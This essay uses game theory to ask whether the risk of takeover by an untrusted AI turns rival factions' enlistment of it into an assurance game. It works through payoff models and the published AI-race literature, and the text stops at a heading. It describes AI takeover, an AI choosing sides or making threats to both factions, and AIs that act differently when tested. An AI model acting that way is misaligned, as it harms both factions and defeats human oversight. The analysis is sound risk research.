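# Does shared danger from an untrusted AI turn rival factions' enlistment of it into an assurance game?

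## Two rival factions and an AI that neither trusts

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It has been a standard way to explain why rivals arm against each other since the early Cold War. Researchers on AI risk now apply it to a newer problem, in which two enemies can each gain an edge by handing power to an AI that might turn on both of them.

Suppose two roughly evenly matched states are at war. Each has access to an AI that plans better than its own general staff. Each could put that AI in charge of the campaign, letting it pick targets, break into enemy networks, fly drones and perhaps decide when to launch missiles. A state that did this while its enemy held back would probably win. But leaders on both sides suspect that the AI has its own aims and might use an army under its command to pursue them, in which case it would matter little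 who was ahead in the war.

The two states are *factions*, a term that also covers the parties to a civil war or two competing companies. A faction *enlists* the AI when it gives the AI real power, such as authority over weapons, money or networks, in order to beat the rival. Otherwise it *refrains*, even if it asks the AI for something like a weather forecast. The AI is *untrusted*, meaning that its users think it may be misaligned (pursuing goals they do not share) but cannot be sure. In a *takeover*, the AI ends up in control and both factions lose.

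Testing the AI more carefully may not settle the factions' suspicion of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that a central training method rewards a system for what it does, while its reasons stay largely unknown, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Current systems can also frequently tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Even without malice, an AI could ruin both factions by using up resources that people need while pursuing some unrelated project.

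The same authors give a reason to think somebody would enlist such a system anyway. Several governments have given assurances about keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them, and automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

### Four games the factions might be playing

Each faction has two choices, so each faces four possible situations. Game theorists label them with letters, here filled in for the war.

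| | Rival refrains | Rival enlists |
|---|---|---|
| **Faction refrains** | R: human commanders fight on, on both sides | S: the faction probably loses, unless the AI takes over |
| **Faction enlists** | T: the faction probably wins, unless the AI takes over | P: neither side has an edge, and AIs run both armies |

Each letter stands for a payoff, a number measuring how much the faction values that situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry gives the traditional names: R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the temptation, S the sucker's payoff and P the punishment. T, S and P each include a chance of AI takeover. T, for instance, averages a likely victory with a possible takeover, each weighted by its chance, so it is lower than the value of victory. As this shared danger becomes likelier or worse, T, S and P all fall but R does not, at least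 if an AI that nobody has enlisted cannot take over by itself.

A faction's *best response* is the choice that gives it the higher payoff, given what the rival does. Comparing the faction's payoffs within one column of the table shows which choice that is. If the same choice is the best response in both columns, it *dominates*, and the faction can make it without guessing what the rival will do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither faction would gain by switching alone.

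So a faction's best choice depends on only two comparisons, T against R and P against S. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, distinguished offensive from defensive incentives to defect. A faction has an offensive reason to enlist the AI if T exceeds R, because it can gain by exploiting a rival that holds back. It has a defensive reason if P exceeds S, because holding back would leave it exposed to a rival that enlists the AI.

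In a *prisoner's dilemma* both reasons apply, and the order from best to worst is T, R, P, S. Enlisting the AI dominates, so both factions enlist it and get P, although both would have preferred R. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation ran the first known experiment on such a game in 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two suspects in separate cells, each better off confessing whatever the other does. A bare promise to refrain is useless here, because each side does better by breaking it even when it is certain that the other will keep its word.

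In an *assurance game*, the only remaining reason to enlist the AI is defensive. R is now the best outcome and S the worst, with T and P in between (Jervis puts T above P, but either order works). Neither choice dominates, because a faction does best to refrain if it is sure its rival will refrain, and to enlist if it is sure its rival will enlist. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both refrain and one where both enlist. When a faction is unsure, how confident it must be in its rival's restraint before refraining depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order.

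In *Chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other, the payoffs rank T, R, S, P, so each faction has the offensive reason to enlist the AI but not the defensive one. Each would like to be the only one to enlist, but if its rival has already done so, adding a second AI makes things worse than accepting the weaker position. The equilibria have one faction enlisting and the other holding back, and the factions may disagree violently about which should do which.

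If neither reason applies, R exceeds T and S exceeds P, so refraining is best whatever the rival does. This game is usually called harmony, but *dominant restraint* is a better name when the players are two states at war. A faction in this position would keep its AI out of the war even if the enemy's AI was winning the war for the other side.

Whether the factions face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game determines what an agreement between them would have to achieve. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) consider two states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They argue that this race is better described as an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, than as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires rewards or penalties big enough to reorder the payoffs, and they doubt that any realistic commitment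 between states could do that when a state's survival is at stake. In an assurance game, the two sides can cooperate without any change to the payoffs if each has good grounds for believing that the other will refrain, though that is still hard to arrange in the middle of a war.

The assurance game is also commonly called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a hare. The word "assurance" goes back to Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967), which was about how much a society should save. As Hammond (2008) explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, Sen compared a many-person prisoner's dilemma, which he called the isolation paradox, with a variant in which each person does best to cooperate if everyone else does.

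Jervis applied the idea to relations between states and connected it to what he called the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. He also asked why a hunter who prefers stag would expect his companions to desert. He answered that they might not understand the situation, might lose control at the sight of a rabbit, or might distrust someone else in the party. Voicing the suspicion that others will desert makes desertion even more likely.

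Jervis found a real ranking of these payoffs in a 1903 British army memorandum about a proposed railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compares Britain building alone (a considerable defensive advantage), Russia building alone (much worse for Britain) and both building (a good deal of money spent and nobody better off), and it recommends building. As Jervis notes, it leaves out the possibility that neither side builds. Anyone who argues for enlisting an AI because the enemy will do it anyway makes the same omission, comparing P (both enlist it) with S (only the enemy does) and ignoring R (neither does).

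Putting R back does not by itself turn the situation into an assurance game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that casts AI-safety situations as games, contains a similar scenario. The defence minister of a mid-sized state is negotiating with its main rival over drones that kill without human confirmation. Parliament and the public fear falling behind, but they also fear unleashing a technology that nobody can control. The benchmark still classes this as a prisoner's dilemma, because the minister's best outcome is to press ahead while the rival keeps to the limits. A real danger that both sides recognise changes the game only if it is large enough to pull T below R.

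*GT-HarmBench* also classifies types of situation, treating capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Enlisting an untrusted AI fits both types, which is a good reason to analyze the payoffs rather than rely on the category.

### Danger from the AI and danger from the rival

Nuclear deterrence can also make restraint worthwhile, and it is easy to confuse with the mechanism at issue here. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a case in which both sides can retaliate after an attack, but a first strike destroys part of the enemy's ability to do so. If neither side strikes, each gets 0. If only one strikes, the attacker gets −2 because of the retaliation and the other side gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. The payoffs therefore rank R > T > P > S, which makes this an assurance game.

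In that example, T stays below R because the enemy would fire back. If none of the enemy's missiles survived, the attacker would have no retaliation to fear and so no reason for restraint. Shared danger works differently because the AI harms the faction that enlisted it, even if the rival surrenders on the first day. Defeating the rival quickly doesn't reduce that risk, and may remove the only other army that could have helped contain the AI. Better evidence that the AI is safe does reduce it.

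The essay offers a clearer historical parallel than deterrence. While building the atomic bomb, physicists feared that a detonation could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They calculated before the test that the probability was small. Had they found it to be large, every country would have had a reason not to detonate the bomb, even if no one could retaliate.

This difference answers part of a common objection. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in the essay, argues that mutual deterrence cannot work for advanced AI, since nobody could retaliate once a rival had built one in secret and switched it on. That is a fair point about retaliation, but it doesn't address the risk that the rival's AI turns on the rival, and Ash himself allows that a high enough chance of catastrophe would change the calculation.

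The rival can also be dangerous before anyone enlists an AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers foreign governments that fear for their countries' survival if the United States alone acquires powerful AI, and that may attack first to prevent it, even at the risk of nuclear escalation. Rendall and colleagues distinguish between the dangers of being overtaken by a rival, setting off a war, and losing control of the AI. Only loss of control counts as shared danger here. In S, the refraining faction risks being overtaken. Fear of attack or reprisal affects real governments and can produce restraint that looks the same as restraint from fear of the AI, so it must be set aside to see whether the danger from the AI is enough on its own.

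### Enlisting an AI and building one

Most of the published models, including Katzke and Futerman's and the essay's, describe a race to build an advanced AI. Much of their reasoning also applies to a war in which the AI already exists, but some of their assumptions do not.

The essay assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. It also assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds one. In the war, however, both factions may enlist the AI at once, and the loser's AI may be as able to seize control as the winner's. In a reply to a reader, the essay's author accepts that the game can change once a loser's misaligned AI can also bring disaster. And if both factions refrain, either can still enlist the AI later.

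Building a frontier system takes a long time, and a state that starts late may never catch up. But enlisting a system that already runs could be quick, so a faction may be able to hold back, watch its rival and respond, provided it survives the opening blow. Jervis made the general point that states able to withstand being cheated once need not arm merely because others might.

The largest difference is that an existing AI, unlike a blueprint, can take part in the bargaining. It might choose a side. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who imagined an AI sending copies of its own code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promising to help them dominate the world. It might serve both sides, and then two armies that believe they are fighting each other could answer to copies of one system with one set of aims. Or it might make its own offers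 and threats to both factions.

Some authors therefore treat the AI as a player. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets up a game in which the human authorities either trust the AI or move against it first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI expects confrontation to leave it worse off than peace, trust and cooperation can hold. Otherwise, conflict is the only equilibrium. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar trap, in which humans and AI might each have an incentive to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

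The two-faction table leaves out that second game. It replaces the AI's possible decisions with a chance of takeover, as though the AI were a reactor that might melt down. Most models of the race make the same simplification, which keeps the focus on the rivalry between the factions. But it omits the possibility that an AI with its own aims might wait until both armies have exhausted each other.

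If the AI is treated only as a hazard, the question is which of the four games the factions are playing, and in particular whether enlisting is each side's best move whatever the other does or whether each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Answers differ on three points. The first is how much a second enlistment adds to the chance of takeover, which may be a lot or almost nothing. The second is how bad defeat is compared with takeover, because a faction that sees conquest by its enemy as nearly the end of everything has little left to protect by refraining. The third is what each side must believe about the other, including whether the enemy's leaders see the same danger in the AI.

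## How the size of the danger decides which game is played

The order of R, T, S and P determines which of the four games the factions are playing, and simple arithmetic gives that order for any level of danger. The model below uses invented numbers for illustration. It treats the AI as a hazard with a fixed chance of going wrong and assumes the two factions are identical.

### The payoffs

Let victory be worth 1, defeat 0, and takeover by the AI −D. D then measures how much worse takeover is than defeat, as a multiple of the gap between victory and defeat. If D is 0, a faction is indifferent between losing to the AI and losing to its enemy. If D is 2, it prefers certain defeat to a gamble that ends in either victory or takeover whenever the chance of takeover is more than one in three.

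Three more numbers describe the AI's effect on the war. The first, w, is the chance that a faction beats its rival if it alone enlists the AI and no takeover happens. It must be above one half, or the AI would be no help. The other two are p1, the chance of takeover if one faction enlists the AI, and p2, the chance if both do. A faction that refrains while its rival enlists the AI runs the same risk p1 as the rival, because a takeover would not spare it.

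If both factions refrain, they are evenly matched and each has an even chance of winning:

R = 1/2

If a faction enlists alone, there is no takeover with probability 1 − p1, and it then wins with probability w. Otherwise it gets −D:

T = (1 − p1)w − p1·D

The faction that refrains alone wins only if there is no takeover and the enlister loses anyway:

S = (1 − p1)(1 − w) − p1·D

If both enlist, their advantages cancel out and only the danger is left:

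P = (1 − p2)/2 − p2·D

This model leaves out a good deal. It assumes that each faction chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and that the AI has no chance of taking over if neither faction enlists it. It also assumes that one faction wins the war unless the AI takes over, although a stalemate would give the same R and P if both sides valued it halfway between victory and defeat.

### Two tests

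Take first a rival that refrains. Enlisting against it raises the chance of victory from 1/2 to w, a gain of w − 1/2. But with probability p1 the AI takes over, and the faction gets −D in place of a war that was worth w to it on average, a loss of w + D. Refraining is better when the expected loss is larger than the gain, which means when

p1 > (w − 1/2)/(w + D)

Now take a rival that enlists. The danger p1 is already there, and the faction cannot remove it by refraining. All it can do is avoid adding to it, so what matters is the difference between p2 and p1. Refraining is better when

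p2 − p1 > (1 − p1)(w − 1/2)/(D + 1/2)

After dividing both sides by 1 − p1, the left side is (p2 − p1)/(1 − p1), the chance that the second enlistment brings a takeover in a war where the first would not have. I call this the *added risk*. The right side is (w − 1/2)/(D + 1/2), again a gain divided by a loss. The gain is the rise in the faction's chance of victory from 1 − w back to 1/2 when it enlists, and the loss is that even chance plus D, both of which a takeover would inflict.

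With w = 0.8 and D = 2, the first test requires p1 to exceed 10.7% (0.3 divided by 2.8), and the second requires the added risk to exceed 12% (0.3 divided by 2.5). The second threshold is slightly higher because a faction facing an AI-led enemy has less to lose from a takeover than one that was about to win.

Each test checks one of the two reasons for enlisting that Jervis called offensive and defensive. In *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) call the payoff differences T − R and P − S greed and fear, respectively, without referring to emotions. A faction passes the first test when greed is negative and the second when fear is negative.

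*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar pair of thresholds for states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, one for a rival that pauses and one for a rival that races. It fixes the risk from a racing state at 15% and works out how bad a loss of control would have to be for pausing to be the better choice. The first test can likewise be used to find how large D must be. If w is 0.8 and a lone enlistment carries a 20% chance of takeover, refraining beats enlisting against a restrained rival when D is above 0.7. At 5%, D must be above 5.2, and at 1% it must be above 29. A faction that thinks takeover is unlikely can have good reason to hold back only if it thinks takeover would be far worse than losing the war.

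The threshold also depends on how useful the AI is. With D at 2, enlisting an AI against a restrained rival is not worthwhile once p1 exceeds 3.8% if the AI raises the chance of victory to 60%, or once p1 exceeds 16.7% if it guarantees victory.

### Four cases

A faction can pass or fail each test separately, and each of the four combinations produces one of the four games. The table shows one example of each, all with w = 0.8 and D = 2.

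| p1 | p2 | Added risk | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 2.1% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.325 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 22% | 2.5% | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.05 | Assurance game |
| 5% | 20% | 15.8% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.00 | Chicken |
| 20% | 40% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.50 | Dominant restraint |

In the first row, if the rival refrains, a faction gets 0.66 by enlisting the AI and 0.50 by refraining. If the rival enlists, it gets 0.325 by enlisting and 0.09 by refraining. Enlisting is better in both cases, so both factions enlist and each gets 0.325, although each would have got 0.50 if both had refrained.

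When p1 rises to 20%, a faction whose enemy refrains from enlisting the AI does better by refraining too. Enlisting alone would get it 0.24, less than half of what it would get if both refrained. But if its enemy enlists, the faction gets −0.24 by refraining and −0.05 by enlisting. So a faction that expects its enemy to enlist will still enlist, even though the result is slightly worse for it than surrendering would be if neither side had enlisted the AI.

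In the third row, a lone enlistment is as safe as in the first, so each faction is again tempted to enlist while its rival holds back. But a second enlistment raises the chance of takeover from 5% to 20%. A faction whose enemy has already enlisted gets 0.09 by holding back and 0 by joining in, though a slightly smaller D would make joining in the better choice. In the last row, holding back is better by 0.26 in both columns.

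The second and third rows show that a single estimate of the danger isn't enough to identify the game. If both factions enlist, the chance of takeover is about one in five in both rows, but one is an assurance game and the other is Chicken. In the assurance game, nearly all of the danger comes from the first enlistment, while in Chicken most of it comes from the second.

### Small dangers create the dilemma

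If the AI were perfectly safe, T would be 0.8, S would be 0.2, and R and P would both be 0.5. Enlisting would dominate, but two armies run by AI would be as evenly matched as two run by people. The game would not be a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would do equally well whether both enlisted or both refrained. Leaders who saw the AI as free to use and harmless would gain nothing from a treaty against enlisting it.

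Ordinary weapons cost money, as the Seistan railway would have, and that expense is enough to put P below R. In the model, enlisting is free, so only the danger can lower P below R. The gap between R and P is p2(D + 1/2), which is positive whenever p2 is, so any danger, however small, turns a harmless competition into a dilemma.

If a second enlistment adds nothing to the danger, so that p1 and p2 are equal, mutual enlistment is worth 0.475 to each side at a danger of 1%. At 10% it is worth only 0.25, the same as a one-in-four chance of winning a war with no AI in it. Yet T is still 0.52, just above R, so each faction would still break a promise to refrain. At 11%, T drops to 0.49, below R, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The dilemma therefore does the most harm when the danger is just below the level at which the game changes.

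*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory version of the first half of this process, in which two players choose in each round between safe and unsafe development. Ignoring risk, two unsafe players earn 2 each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, so both do better by being unsafe and there is no dilemma. But an unsafe player also builds up risk over the race. Once the maximum risk passes about 13%, two players who stay safe can expect to do better overall than two who don't, although unsafe development still earns more in each round. In the experiment, each player's unsafe choices endanger only that player, while in the war the danger also falls on the faction that refrained. The experiment therefore supports the claim that danger can create a dilemma, but it has little bearing on whether shared danger removes one.

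The model also implies that a partial safety improvement can raise the chance of takeover by ending an agreement that the factions were keeping without enforcement. If the AI starts out as dangerous as in the second row of the table and the two factions trust each other, both refrain from enlisting it and the chance of takeover is zero. If engineers then make it much safer, so that the first row applies, enlisting dominates, both factions enlist it, and the chance of takeover rises to 7%. This doesn't mean that the AI should stay dangerous, since two factions that distrusted each other at the start would have enlisted it anyway and faced a 22% chance.

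### How a second enlistment adds to the danger

So far we have let p1 and p2 take any value. In practice they are linked, because the same facts about the AI determine both. Three kinds of link cover most cases.

Economists met the same issue when they studied goods that several people provide together. They usually assume that the amount of such a good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) sets out two alternatives. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the total, as with a sea wall that is only as good as its lowest stretch. Under a best-shot rule, the largest contribution determines it. In the war, the good is freedom from takeover, and the factions contribute to it by not enlisting the AI.

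**One enlistment is enough.** Suppose both factions enlist copies of the same AI, and it needs only one army to take over. If its aims are hostile, it takes over whether it commands one side or both, so p2 equals p1 and restraint is a weakest-link good. The second enlistment adds no risk, so the added risk can never reach the second threshold. If the enemy has enlisted the AI, a faction that refrains makes its own defeat more likely without making takeover less likely, so it always does better to enlist too. Even at a 50% chance of takeover, enlisting gives −0.75 and refraining gives −0.90. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p1 is below 10.7% and an assurance game when it is above.

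Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, get the same two games because in their model one country speeding up is enough to expose both to the full danger of catastrophe. They also consider Chicken and dominant restraint, but conclude that the conditions for them are generally unrealistic. That conclusion follows from their assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger. They acknowledge that it "would change the game" if two accelerating countries were more likely to cause a catastrophe than one.

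p2 could even be lower than p1 if the two factions use different AIs and each AI keeps the other from seizing control. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, with the same 10.7% threshold, but the middle payoffs can switch order. If p1 is 20% and p2 is only 10%, P is 0.25 and T is 0.24, so a faction would slightly prefer both sides enlisting to enlisting alone.

**The risks are independent.** Suppose instead that the factions enlist unrelated systems from different developers, and that each system has its own chance p1 of taking over, whatever happens to the other. The chance that at least one does is

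p2 = 1 − (1 − p1)²

The added risk is then simply p1, so both tests apply to the same number. As p1 rises it first passes 10.7%, where the temptation to enlist alone disappears, and then 12%, where even a faction facing an enlisted enemy prefers to hold back. The assurance game exists only between those two values. Where the band falls, and how wide it is, depends on D:

| D | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Dominant restraint |
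|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p1 below 37.5% | 37.5% to 60% | above 60% |
| 1 | below 16.7% | 16.7% to 20% | above 20% |
| 2 | below 10.7% | 10.7% to 12% | above 12% |
| 10 | below 2.8% | 2.8% to 2.9% | above 2.9% |

If takeover is no worse than defeat, the band of danger that produces an assurance game is wide but begins at a very high level. If takeover is much worse, the band almost vanishes, and rising danger moves the factions almost directly from a dilemma to a game in which neither would enlist the AI, whatever the other did. The assurance game is therefore rather fragile when the risks are truly separate. Chicken cannot occur, because any p1 large enough to pass the second test also passes the first.

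Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same sequence in a model of two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own speed. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing (holding back to let safety catch up) are both equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. The cause is different, though, because the hazard in their model depends on whichever firm is ahead. The leader can therefore limit it alone by slowing down, at least until the other firm catches up. A war between equal factions that each decide once has no such leader.

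The older literature on shared risk might suggest a wider band. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked whether firms have enough incentive to protect themselves against a risk that also depends on what others do, beginning with airline security. With identical agents, they found two equilibria over a wide range of costs and risks, one where everybody invests in protection and one where nobody does. In some situations, an agent's incentive to protect itself shrinks toward zero as more of the others go unprotected. The war lacks this discouraging effect. If the rival's AI is going to take over anyway, a faction's restraint is wasted, but so is the advantage of enlisting, which leaves the balance between them unchanged.

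Real systems would probably fall between these two cases. AIs from different developers may have learned from similar data by similar methods, so a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other more likely. If the added risk were half of p1, for example, the second test would not be met until p1 reached 24%, and the game would be an assurance game for p1 between 10.7% and 24%. This range widens as the two AIs have more in common.

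**In Chicken, the second enlistment adds most of the danger.** The first must be fairly safe, and the second must add more danger than an independent risk would. If p1 is 5%, two independent risks would put p2 at about 9.8%, but Chicken requires p2 to be above 16.4%. This can happen if the AI can't seize control with one army while the other is still under human command, but can once it runs both. Restraint then works like a best-shot good, because one faction's restraint protects both, and each would prefer that the other refrain.

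Heckathorn's *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action* (1996) describes the general rule behind these cases. When the last contributions to a shared good matter most, partial cooperation is worth little, so T falls, and once T is below R a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. When the first contributions matter most, the dilemma moves toward Chicken instead. Heckathorn also found that if the good becomes valuable enough compared with the cost of contributing, cooperation becomes the best choice whatever others do. In the war, raising D has that effect when the risks are independent, but never when one enlistment is enough, because a faction whose rival has enlisted can do nothing to prevent a takeover.

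The AI's capabilities can therefore matter as much as its goals. Suppose both factions agree there is a 20% chance that the AI is hostile. If a hostile AI needs only one army to take over, p1 and p2 are both 20% and the factions are in an assurance game. If it would succeed one time in four with one army but every time with two, p1 is 5% and p2 is 20%, which is Chicken. Two general staffs could believe the same safety report and still be playing different games because they disagree about how large an army the AI would need.

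## The case that it remains a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who write about AI and national security think the shared danger changes little. In their view, each side gains so much by moving alone, and loses so much by being the only one to wait, that moving is best whatever the other side does. Most of them are thinking of the United States and China racing to build advanced AI, and they rarely treat the two comparisons that define the game separately. In both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, P (the payoff when both move) exceeds S (the payoff from waiting alone). The games differ in whether T (the payoff from moving alone) exceeds R (the payoff when both wait).

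### Breakout

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), makes one of the best-known versions of this case. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years. A lead of one to three years could then matter as much as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the Gulf War, when it lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. If AI progress accelerates sharply, he thinks a lead of a few months might matter as much.

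He therefore considers a safety treaty fanciful. "Breakout" is too easy, he writes, because each side would be tempted to start a secret crash programme and would fear that the other already had. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could have overwhelmed the other by secretly building more. An agreement to have no warheads would be unstable because the first cheater would gain a huge advantage, and he thinks an agreement on AI would have the same weakness.

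In the model, this is a claim about w, the chance that a lone enlister wins. Arms control is stable when cheating barely improves the cheater's chances (w close to one half) and unstable when it almost guarantees victory (w close to 1). But even a w of 1 doesn't settle the matter. The first test then says that enlisting alone pays only if p1 is below 0.5/(1 + D), which gives these limits:

| D (how much worse takeover is than defeat) | Highest p1 at which enlisting alone pays, if it guarantees victory |
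|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 9 | 5% |

Aschenbrenner partly answers this by arguing that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it will also understand what it could do for them against their rivals. Leaders' estimates of p1 and w would then rise together, and the growing prize would offset the growing danger. It can do so only up to a point, because w cannot exceed 1, whereas p1 can keep rising past the limit in the table.

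He does not say how likely he thinks a takeover is, so his argument can't be placed in the table. He expects extreme safety risks, but he thinks the greatest existential risk is that people will use AI to develop new means of mass death. That danger comes mostly from the enemy, or from terrorists and rogue states, and a faction can reasonably respond to it by arming itself. It gives the faction much less reason to hold back than the danger that an AI might turn on whoever enlists it.

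His account of the race also implies that p2 is larger than p1. He thinks the United States could slow down and make its AI safe if it had a two-year lead, but would have no margin to do so with a two-month lead. If a lone enlister faces a 5% chance of takeover, D is 2 and w is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when p2 is below 24%, and above that it is Chicken. A frantic race could therefore be dangerous enough that joining it is not always best.

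When the AI already exists, breakout is easier in one respect, since a general staff could quietly hand over its targeting decisions without building a data centre. But a head start may count for less, because a rival that survives the opening attack can quickly enlist an AI of its own, so w depends heavily on how much damage that attack does.

Aschenbrenner's remedy suits a prisoner's dilemma. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in return for accepting limits on the technology. The offer would change the payoffs by making second place tolerable and further competition pointless. It would not assure China of American restraint, since the United States would not be holding back.

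### No way to return fire

Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, argues against deterrence by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. A state can build nuclear weapons and leave them in their silos to deter an attack. With advanced AI, Ash writes, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." A state that abstains from building it therefore has nothing to fire back with. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

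The first part of this is a correct claim about S, but it gives the factions only a defensive reason to enlist.

In the table, the limit reaches 50% only when D is 0, meaning that takeover by the AI is no worse than defeat by the enemy. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, which lowers the limit to 10%. This corresponds to the row where D is 4, because the essay measures catastrophe from the status quo rather than from defeat.

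Uncertainty about the rival could also produce a figure above 50%. Suppose D is 0, enlisting alone guarantees victory, one enlistment is enough for a takeover, and a faction thinks its rival is as likely to enlist as to refrain. Refraining is then the better bet only if p1 is above two thirds. Ash's worry about a rival building in secret suggests that he may have this in mind, and a treaty that nobody can verify might well leave a government that uncertain. But in that case he has shown only that trust would be hard to establish, since a faction that was sure its rival would refrain would need a p1 of only 50%.

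His premise is also weaker when applied to enlistment. For a state that switches on a superintelligence for the first time, building it and using it as a weapon may be the same act. But a state that already has a capable AI can hold it in reserve, without access to weapons. If the enemy enlists an AI, the state can still respond by enlisting its own, though perhaps not in time.

*Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a bleaker version of this argument. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. Since everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize, the rational move is supposedly to treat the risk as a fixed condition of the game and ignore it.

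The risk is fixed only if the rival is going to enlist the AI anyway and a second enlistment adds no risk. If the rival refrains, there is no risk unless the faction creates it by enlisting the AI. The article also compares catastrophe with guaranteed defeat, but a faction that refrains would have an even chance of winning the war if its rival refrained too.

### How much fear of defeat can do

In the essay's race model, the prisoner's dilemma ends at the same point however bad it would be to lose to an enemy with an AI, though a worse defeat may seem to make enlisting first more tempting. If neither side builds an AI, nothing happens, and if only one does, it can't lose to the other. Defeat therefore affects neither the payoff for building alone (T) nor the payoff when neither side builds (R), so fear of it can't turn an assurance game into a dilemma.

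The war is more complicated because a faction can lose it even if nobody enlists an AI. Suppose victory is worth 100, defeat 0 and takeover −200, so that D is 2. If w is 0.8, enlisting against a restrained rival is worthwhile only when p1 is below 10.7%. If defeat is instead worth −100, D falls to 0.5 and the limit rises to 23%. Enlisting becomes more attractive because it makes the faction less likely to lose an ordinary war. If defeat is as bad as takeover, the limit reaches 37.5%, and fear of defeat can't raise it further unless the faction would rather be ruled by the AI than by its enemy.

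Fear of an AI-led enemy lowers S and makes distrust more harmful, but it gives a faction no reason to enlist the AI when its enemy refrains. Fear of losing the existing war does give it a reason, and if strong enough, that fear can restore the prisoner's dilemma when the danger from the AI is moderate.

### Valuing the lead itself

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer a formal version of the case. Most of their paper concerns an economy in which AI agents produce work faster than people can check it, but one short section treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. They define a country's security as

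security = own AI capability − ψ × rival's AI capability

where ψ (the Greek letter psi) is a rivalry coefficient, a positive number that measures how much the country minds its rival's strength. They assume that making an AI safer slows its progress. Each country then cuts safety to the lowest level it can live with, because a country that pauses loses ground to one that does not. In the war, the equivalent would be a faction removing human checks on its AI's decisions so that its army can act faster.

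If enlisting provides one unit of capability and refraining none, the formula gives R = 0, T = 1, S = −ψ and P = 1 − ψ. Enlisting is better by exactly one unit whatever the rival does, even if ψ is zero. The rivalry coefficient ψ affects only how much each faction loses when its rival enlists. If ψ is 2, both enlisting gives each faction −1, which is worse than both refraining, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If ψ is 0.5, both enlisting gives each faction 0.5, which is better than both refraining, so neither has any reason to want a treaty.

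Enlisting is dominant because the security formula has no term for takeover, although Catalini and colleagues count misaligned AI as a harm to society elsewhere in the paper. Suppose that the expected harm from takeover is 1.5 units to each faction, whether one or both enlist, and ψ is still 2. T falls to −0.5, below R, while P, at −2.5, is still above S, at −3.5, so the game becomes an assurance game. It would still be one if ψ were 10, because ψ cancels out of both comparisons. Even factions that care much more about their relative strength would each prefer to refrain if the other does.

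The paper also justifies leaving takeover out by arguing that strategic defeat is an immediate risk while misalignment is "prospective". In effect, this claims that leaders discount takeover because it would come later, which can be expressed as a smaller D. If the delay cut D from 2 to 1, for example, the limit on p1 at a w of 0.8 would rise from 10.7% to 16.7%. Leaders who expect to be out of office by the time of a takeover might discount it far more steeply.

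That argument is good for AI that spreads gradually through an economy. It is weaker when an AI commands an army, because the AI could turn on its users at any point in the war, perhaps before they have beaten the enemy.

### Handing the advantage to China

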